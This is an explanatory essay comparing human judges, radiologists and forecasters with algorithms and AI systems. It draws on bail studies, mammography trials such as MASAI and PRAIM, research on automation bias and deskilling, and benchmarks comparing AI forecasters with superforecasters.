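In the mid-Atlantic city, judges received an algorithm's scores and recommendations and could override them for any reason. The algorithm was a simple points system based mainly on age, criminal record and current charges. Angelova and colleagues had data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

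A judge might override the algorithm because she predicts differently or because she will accept more risk. To isolate the first reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If she released 85 per cent of defendants, they compared their misconduct (missing court or getting arrested again) with the misconduct expected from the 85 per cent the algorithm rated least risky.

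Some of those low-scoring defendants had been kept in jail, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved if released. They took all defendants below a given score and plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among those released. They fitted a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

By this method, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their decisions raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that estimate has a standard error of 14 points.

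The comparison with chance depends heavily on how many of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct, or 13.2 for every 100 defendants, jailed or released. The fitted line puts this figure at 14.7 if everyone had been released. The 17 people in jail would then have added only 1.5, a rate of about 9 per cent, so the judges would have jailed people who were safer than those they released. But the estimate of 14.7 has a standard error of 1.0. If the true figure were two standard errors higher, at 16.7, the rate among the jailed would be about 20 per cent, and the judges would have jailed riskier people than they released.

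The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for every possible outcome beyond that point, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also held when they counted only new crimes, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. Decision trees like those in the New York study would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points, which fits Dawes's finding that simple weights lose little accuracy.

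The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck does not seem to explain this, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. The better judges had no more experience than their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often. Previous work in law enforcement was the only background characteristic that clearly mattered, and it made a judge less likely to do better than the algorithm.

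To find out what the better judges were doing, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 into a high-skill and a low-skill group. The division is rough, because the estimates for individual judges are imprecise, and the high-skill group includes anyone whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent. Both groups used the facts in the score in much the same way. They differed in how they used facts that the score left out:

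| Information outside the score | Low-skill judges | High-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| No telephone number, or an address in another state (weak signs of risk) | More likely to detain | Less likely to detain |
| Warnings in the report, such as a threat to a victim (real signs of risk) | More likely to release | Less likely to release |
| A different defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime while on release | Released 5.6 points fewer people over the next four shifts | No clear change |

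The high-skill judges also set money bail less often and ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems more often. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford, and the low-skill judges on demographic factors such as race.

This is the best evidence so far for Meehl's broken-leg argument, since some judges did find facts that justified overruling the algorithm. It also shows that judges rarely managed this. A court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would struggle to identify them, because experience doesn't predict which judges do better and each judge's record is noisy.

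### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk assessment called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed rule then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

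In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. They calculated the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge did not see it.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
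| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70 to 75.5 per cent. The judge's overall use of cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2 per cent of cases without the recommendation and 25.6 per cent with it.

Random assignment lets the researchers measure a change in errors without knowing how every defendant would have behaved. They count it as an error when the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or sets cash bail for someone who would have turned up without it. Suppose the judge gives signature bonds to 75 of 100 defendants without the tool, and 12 of them miss court. With the tool, she gives them to 75 of another 100, and 10 miss court. Both groups should contain the same number of people who would miss court on a signature bond, so she must have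 set cash bail for two more of them in the second group. Since she set cash bail for 25 people in each group, she must also have set it for two fewer people who would have turned up. She has therefore made two fewer errors of each kind, or four fewer in total.

In the actual trial, the tool made no statistically significant difference to the judge's errors on any of the three outcomes. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

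Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the tool's recommendation replaced the judge's decision. The trial did not test this, but the researchers lacked the relevant outcome only where the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash. For those cases, they calculated the best and worst possible results. Across that range, the tool alone would still have demanded cash from substantially more people who would have caused no trouble. Its total error rate on violent crime was also higher than the judge's. Replacing the judge with a large language model gave worse results too, although that test dates from 2024 and the models have since improved a great deal.

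These results come from interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method. The trial also measured cash bail rather than detention, and some defendants paid it and went home.

### Why the studies disagree

In New York and the mid-Atlantic city the algorithm beat most judges, but in Wisconsin it did worse than the judge. Much of this difference comes from whether the researchers held the release rate constant. Kleinberg et al. and Angelova et al. gave the algorithm the same release rate as the judges, so they tested which ranked defendants better by risk. The Wisconsin researchers tested the recommendations as the county had set them, which called for cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the judge.

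A stricter rule produces more false alarms even if its ranking is excellent. About 5 per cent of the Wisconsin defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If a rule requires cash from 36 people in 100, including all five who would be arrested for such a crime, it still requires cash from 31 who would not. The trial therefore shows that the recommendations were too harsh if both kinds of error count equally, but not whether the judge could rank defendants better than the tool. The 2020 analysis similarly concluded that the recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a county considers misconduct harmful enough.

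The studies also measured different outcomes in different places. New York's main figures count missed court dates, the mid-Atlantic study combines missed court dates with new arrests, and the Wisconsin trial analyses three outcomes separately. The mid-Atlantic city built its score from data on local defendants and updated it several times, whereas courts in many parts of the country use the Public Safety Assessment. Judges also differ in skill, so if one in ten can beat an algorithm, a trial in a single county may have included one who can.

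Finally, the studies rely on different assumptions about unobserved outcomes. The New York simulation assumes that jailed defendants resemble released ones with similar records, and the mid-Atlantic study assumes that a trend across judges would continue if every defendant were released. The trial needs neither assumption to measure the effect of showing a judge the score, so it is the strongest evidence on that narrower question. Its result is also consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

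### How much risk justifies detention

Even with a perfect estimate of risk, someone would still have to decide how much crime must be prevented to justify jailing people who have not been convicted. The New York model could have reduced crime by a quarter or jailing by about two-fifths, but no one could choose between the two from its predictions alone.

One way to decide is to set a threshold from the costs, as in the doctor's example. If detention costs D and prevents misconduct that would cost H, it is worthwhile only when the probability of misconduct is above D / H. Angelova and colleagues give figures for estimating both. They value 300 fewer offences a year at $2.8 million, or about $9,300 each, and the release of 1,950 more people at $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or about $30,000 each. At those averages D / H is more than 3. A probability can't exceed 1, so detention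 would cost more than it saves even for someone certain to offend.

The average combines offences as different as missed court dates and assaults, and the researchers deliberately chose the lowest available cost for each type. The threshold depends mostly on the value a court gives to the harm. If a court feared an attack and valued the harm at $300,000, the threshold would be 10 per cent. The calculation also treats a month of freedom as worth only the money a person would have earned or received.

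Some people reject the comparison. Julia Dressel, a computer scientist who has studied risk scores, told Yale Scientific that courts shouldn't take away anyone's liberty on the basis of risk before a fair trial. She was praising New York's bail reform, which took effect in January 2020. At first it let most people accused of nonviolent offences go free without bail, whatever their predicted risk, so a model's accuracy didn't matter in their cases. The opposing view is that when a court ignores a high risk, the harm falls on future victims, who haven't been convicted of anything either.

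Where courts use scores, someone has already taken a position on this question. Dane County's rule for turning scores into recommendations reflects how much misconduct the county will tolerate, and the mid-Atlantic city recommends detention for anyone with the highest score for new crime. The judge still signs the order, but Albright's results suggest that officials who choose a cut-off influence the decision even when the resulting recommendation gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

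## Screening for cancer

Breast screening suits machine learning better than bail does. A radiologist who reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, either sends the woman home until the next round or calls her back for more tests. Developers can train a system on millions of past images, and screening programmes usually learn the outcome of either decision, whereas a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned. Further tests show whether the women called back have cancer, and many of the cancers that radiologists miss cause symptoms within a year or two.

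### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, though many countries have too few radiologists to keep this up. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how double reading works in Germany. Two radiologists read the images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. If they still have doubts, they recall the woman for an ultrasound or other tests.

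Of every 1,000 women in the German study, radiologists recalled about 42 for more tests, and 6 of them had cancer. Most women who are recalled therefore learn that they don't have cancer, after some anxious days and sometimes a needless biopsy.

Screening also misses cancers. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Some of these tumours were visible on the earlier images, and others grew afterwards. The German programme's sensitivity, the percentage of cancers it detected, was only 70 to 72 per cent between 2011 and 2016 despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Its specificity is the percentage of women without cancer whom it clears.

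### The Swedish trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used a program called Transpara to decide how many radiologists should read each woman's images. The program scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's images without AI.

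The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The table combines the final results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), with earlier results compiled in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The recall and false-positive rates cover only the first 80,033 women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
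|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44 per cent fewer readings. An image read by one radiologist instead of two needs half as many readings, so about 88 per cent of the images must have gone to a single radiologist.

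That saving would not be worthwhile if single readers missed more cancers. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI-supported reading as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 per cent. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower with AI-supported reading, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported reading therefore met this criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

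The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise.

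The next screening would have found some of these cancers, perhaps at a stage that is harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, and doctors call detecting such a cancer overdiagnosis. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out how it would have developed, so screening has a selective labels problem too. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* add that it did not record ethnicity or assess cost-effectiveness.

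In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past images, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read the images of the other 13 per cent. But the program also gave its top score to 45 per cent of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or dismissed at screening.

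### The German study

MASAI tested one program in one country's screening system. The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 sites. It used a program made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. The program tagged 57 per cent of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist and classified 1.5 per cent as highly suspicious. It showed an alert marking the suspicious area only if a radiologist had judged one of these highly suspicious examinations to be normal. The radiologist could then accept or reject the alert.

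Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw such an alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times. This led to 541 recalls, and 204 of the recalled women (38 per cent) had cancer. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose images the program had tagged as normal. Twenty of them (1 per cent) had cancer, which the program working alone would have missed. Nobody yet knows how many women had cancer among those whose alerts were rejected.

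Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once.

A hypothetical example shows how this distorts the comparison. A radiologist has 600 examinations tagged normal, with no cancers among them, and 400 others with eight cancers. She uses AI to read all 600 and 100 of the others, and reads the remaining 300 without it. If she finds every cancer either way, the AI group has about two cancers in 700 examinations and the control group six in 300. AI appears to do much worse, although it made no difference. Comparing only examinations with the same tag removes the distortion.

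Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the tag and for which radiologists had read the images. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, and little to those from radiologists who almost always worked one way. The correction matters a great deal:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
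| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The higher detection rate appears with or without the correction, but the claim that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on it. The researchers repeated the analysis with a dummy treatment in place of AI and found almost no effect, which is reassuring. However, the correction cannot remove bias from factors the records leave out, such as a radiologist switching software because an image looked difficult.

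PRAIM gives good evidence that AI can work in ordinary clinics with different equipment and staff, but weaker evidence than MASAI on how much of the improvement AI caused. It has no results yet on interval cancers. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct. These do not always become invasive, so overdiagnosis is a concern in Germany too.

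### Advice that turns out to be wrong

In both studies the program helped decide how much attention an image received. A simpler way to use AI is to show radiologists its assessment of every image and let them decide. This works only if they can tell which assessments are right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to overlook what it failed to flag, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong.

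Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a grade that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen these grades themselves. To build trust, they made the first ten correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists graded correctly.

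| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures do not show how much harm AI would do in a clinic. The radiologists never graded the images without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns includes both the benefit of good advice and the damage from bad advice. Sánchez points out that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's health depended on the answers in the study.

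Radiologists can also search less carefully when a program finds nothing. In an eye-tracking study, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. With AI, the readers were less likely to look at the cancer and spent less time on it, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this study too is better evidence of how the mistake happens than of how often it happens.

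PRAIM's program showed an alert only after the radiologist had committed to an opinion, which guarded against part of this problem. But its "normal" tags were visible from the start. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias may have helped by discouraging radiologists from recalling healthy women. The same bias would also make them more likely to miss a cancer that the program had tagged as normal.

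People defer to human experts as well as to machines. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Why good advice may not help

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability behind each AI suggestion might reduce automation bias. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists saw AI predictions, information that the AI lacked, or both. The extra information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

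Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own observations.

A made-up case shows how the errors interact. One patient in ten has a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The AI's reading of a scan multiplies the odds by 9, which makes them even, a probability of 50 per cent. By itself, the radiologist's reading of the same scan would multiply the odds by 3 if it looks suspicious to her and divide them by 3 if it looks clear. But the AI's reading already reflects everything she can see, so the correct probability is 50 per cent in both cases.

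| | Scan looks suspicious to her | Scan looks clear to her |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 50% | 50% |
| She treats the two readings as independent | 75% | 25% |
| She also counts the AI's factor of 9 as only 3 | 50% | 10% |

When she agrees with the AI, the errors happen to cancel out. When she disagrees, both errors move her estimate away from the AI's, leaving it at 10 per cent, the same as without the scan. She would be right to combine her evidence fully with the AI's if hers came from another source, such as a conversation with the patient.

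The finding that radiologists trust AI too little may be compatible with Dratsch's finding that they follow it into error. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and they received a grade instead of a probability. Because radiologists have trouble telling when the AI is right, they could also trust it too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong.

Open-ended diagnosis may make this harder still. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases using ordinary reference sources, and some also had GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check an alert by looking at the marked area, but that checking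 a full diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to reach it. The trial did not test that explanation, and it used only six cases and a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI advice. They reach the same conclusion in their August 2026 revision of the paper. Dividing cases spares the radiologist the difficulty of combining two opinions about the same image, but it requires a reliable way to assign each case.

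MASAI and PRAIM only partly follow this approach. The programs sorted the images and also gave radiologists advice, and neither study can separate the effect of the sorting from that of the advice. A radiologist still read every image. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, went further and replaced one of the two readers with AI. Eisemann and colleagues report that this arrangement found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and led to 4 per cent fewer recalls.

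The PRAIM researchers also estimated what would happen if nobody read the images tagged as normal. Radiologists' workload would fall by 57 per cent, and recalls would be 15 per cent lower than with ordinary double reading. Detection would still be about 17 per cent higher, because the alerts helped radiologists find many more cancers than would be missed in the unread images. The estimate is based on past decisions, and radiologists might behave differently if they no longer read the easy cases.

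People must still decide whether to accept the estimated trade-off. Twenty of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group would have gone undetected at screening, but there would have been fewer needless recalls and radiologists would have saved many hours. A programme that finds this unacceptable can let the AI clear a smaller share of images. Vara had set its thresholds to tag about 60 per cent of images as normal, and a more cautious setting would save less work.

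Responsibility is less settled. Sánchez notes that a doctor may face a claim for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice. According to a September 2026 opinion article he cites, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Dratsch thinks radiologists who feel accountable for their decisions will be less prone to automation bias. That seems plausible, but accountability could also lead them to recall more healthy women, since it is easier to blame someone for a missed cancer than for an unnecessary test.

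### Skill without the machine

Even when AI improves results, doctors may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence of this loss, called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking possible growths on the screen. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, such software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

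Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The doctors were experienced, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

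Margondai and colleagues summarise several objections that critics have raised. The study included only 19 doctors. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so haste could explain some of the decline. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though one might expect them to if the doctors had lost skill. The comparison was also not randomised, so a change over time unrelated to AI could have produced the same result.

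*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

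| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. With so few examinations from them, the trial could also have missed a modest change.

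The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided performance only while doctors are using it regularly. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less with the software on, a habit that could carry over to examinations without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

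A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues likewise found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, though doctors may have improved for other reasons over so long a period. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested people who learned colonoscopy with AI from the start. The Polish doctors were experienced, and even the inexperienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

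## Forecasting political and economic events

Someone forecasting whether a coalition government will fall before the summer can find perhaps a few dozen comparable coalitions, whereas a radiologist's next image resembles millions of earlier ones. The evidence about the current coalition is a mixture of polls, speeches and rumours that point in different directions, and nobody has put it into a table that a formula could use. For a long time this made political and economic forecasting look like a job for human judgement, in the sense of estimating without a formula.

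The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that seasoned experts often did no better than chance at forecasting political and economic events. In 2025, the forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future argued that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, partly because they lacked the feel for how things usually go that people get from life experience. By August 2026, the same forecaster, who had meanwhile been working with an AI forecasting company called Preseen, thought machines were close to matching the best people.

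Political and economic forecasts are easier to study than most open-ended decisions. Similar past cases are scarce, but the outcome is eventually clear, such as whether a government fell or survived. Researchers can therefore score people and machines on the same questions.

### Scoring a forecast

Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, they could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

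Researchers usually compare forecasters by the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the government an 80 per cent chance of falling scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it falls and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it survives. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

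Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70 per cent and reports that, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. It would worsen to 0.30 if she said 100 per cent and to 0.25 if she said 50 per cent.

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published by Good Judgment, compares superforecasters' predictions, which the company sells, with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. A price of 43 cents on the dollar implies a 43 per cent chance. Across 16 races, the superforecasters' average score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101. Both averages assume a result in Alaska, where counting had not finished.

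In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52 per cent chance and the market gave him 43 per cent. He won, so the superforecasters scored 0.23 and the market scored 0.32. That one race accounts for about two-fifths of the superforecasters' overall lead. If he had lost, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. Telling two good forecasters apart therefore takes many more than 16 questions.

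### From a human lead to likely parity

The best-known claim that machines have caught up with human forecasters appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test with two kinds of question. A program generates the "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events.

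People were still clearly ahead in 2025. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported that a language model from October 2024 scored 0.117 and the best AI system a year later scored 0.102, where lower is better. Superforecasters led that system by 0.017, so they scored about 0.085. That is roughly as good as always giving the correct answer a probability of 71 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the best AI system. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected parity in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

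AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, since machines have an obvious advantage at looking up figures.

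### How the systems work

Most of these systems use ordinary language models inside a program that guides their research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls this program a scaffold. Cassi's scaffold breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards results that are old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning and produces the final number. xAI used a simpler method. It gave its model the question, web search and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts.

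A good forecast usually starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If 6 of the last 40 comparable coalitions fell within six months, a forecaster might start at 15 per cent and adjust for whatever is unusual about the current one. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tells its own AI forecasters to reason in a similar way. They have to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes. Metaculus also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

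Machines can do far more of this research than a person has time for. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Telling the Future estimates that a language model does in half an hour what would take a person a week. Its author now thinks human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do.

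Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, then change its instructions and test it again. A person who already knows who won an election can't be reliably tested on it this way. A model trained on later news has the same problem, so these tests are reliable only if its training data end before the event.

Averaging several forecasts cancels some of the noise, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists, but this helps only if the added forecasts are good enough. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten of the best bots came closer to its top human forecasters than the best bot did alone. A team of all 173 bots did clearly worse.

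### Objections to the parity claim

The human forecasts in ForecastBench are a single set that 39 superforecasters made on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In earlier randomised trials, forecasters who worked in teams consistently did better than individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the criticism is sound because the 2024 figures measure how well people make one quick forecast by themselves. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

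"Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weaker claim than "equal". If Google DeepMind's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 14 per cent of the time. For Cassi's system the figure is 41 per cent. These results don't rule out a real difference, and many of the systems' uncertainty ranges overlap. The Institute says the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

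A more serious objection is that forecasters on market questions can see a recent market price and could get a respectable score by copying it. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, calculated what copying is worth on the index that ForecastBench now uses, where higher is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 50:

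| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| The Institute's standard models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The standard models' forecasts were almost useless without the price as an input, and with it they were still less accurate than the price itself. Of 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. With so many sets, a few will beat the price by luck, and after a correction for this, none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that the correction should not apply to these two, because other people had singled them out beforehand. Without it, both beat the price.

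The superforecasters had seen market prices too, so the objection applies to both sides. The market questions therefore test who can improve on a price, and don't show how well either side would do on a question that nobody is betting on. The price clearly matters for Cassi's system. Bastani and colleagues report that an extra step in an earlier version, in which a model reviewed any forecast that differed sharply from the market, improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

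The Financial Times compared forecasts of American interest-rate decisions by an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market, but its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters were certain it would come, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI at first below 90 per cent. The superforecasters were more accurate, but the difference between 92 and 100 per cent on a single decision changes the Brier score by less than 0.01.

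Good Judgment also criticises the questions. One of the Institute's examples of a market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a foreign ministry is unlikely to need to know. ForecastBench has so far included only yes-or-no questions, whereas a finance ministry may need a range for next year's oil price. The Institute planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

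### Fresh contests against people

Metaculus avoids several of these problems by asking people and machines the same new questions each season. Ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, compete as a team against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It also includes questions whose answer is a number or one of several options. The table gives the bots' average score against the Pros, where 0 means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the Pros did better.

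| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress for a year and then almost closed the gap with the Pros. In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots did better, their margin tended to be larger. The bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on the others, but the 21 numerical questions were too few to establish a pattern.

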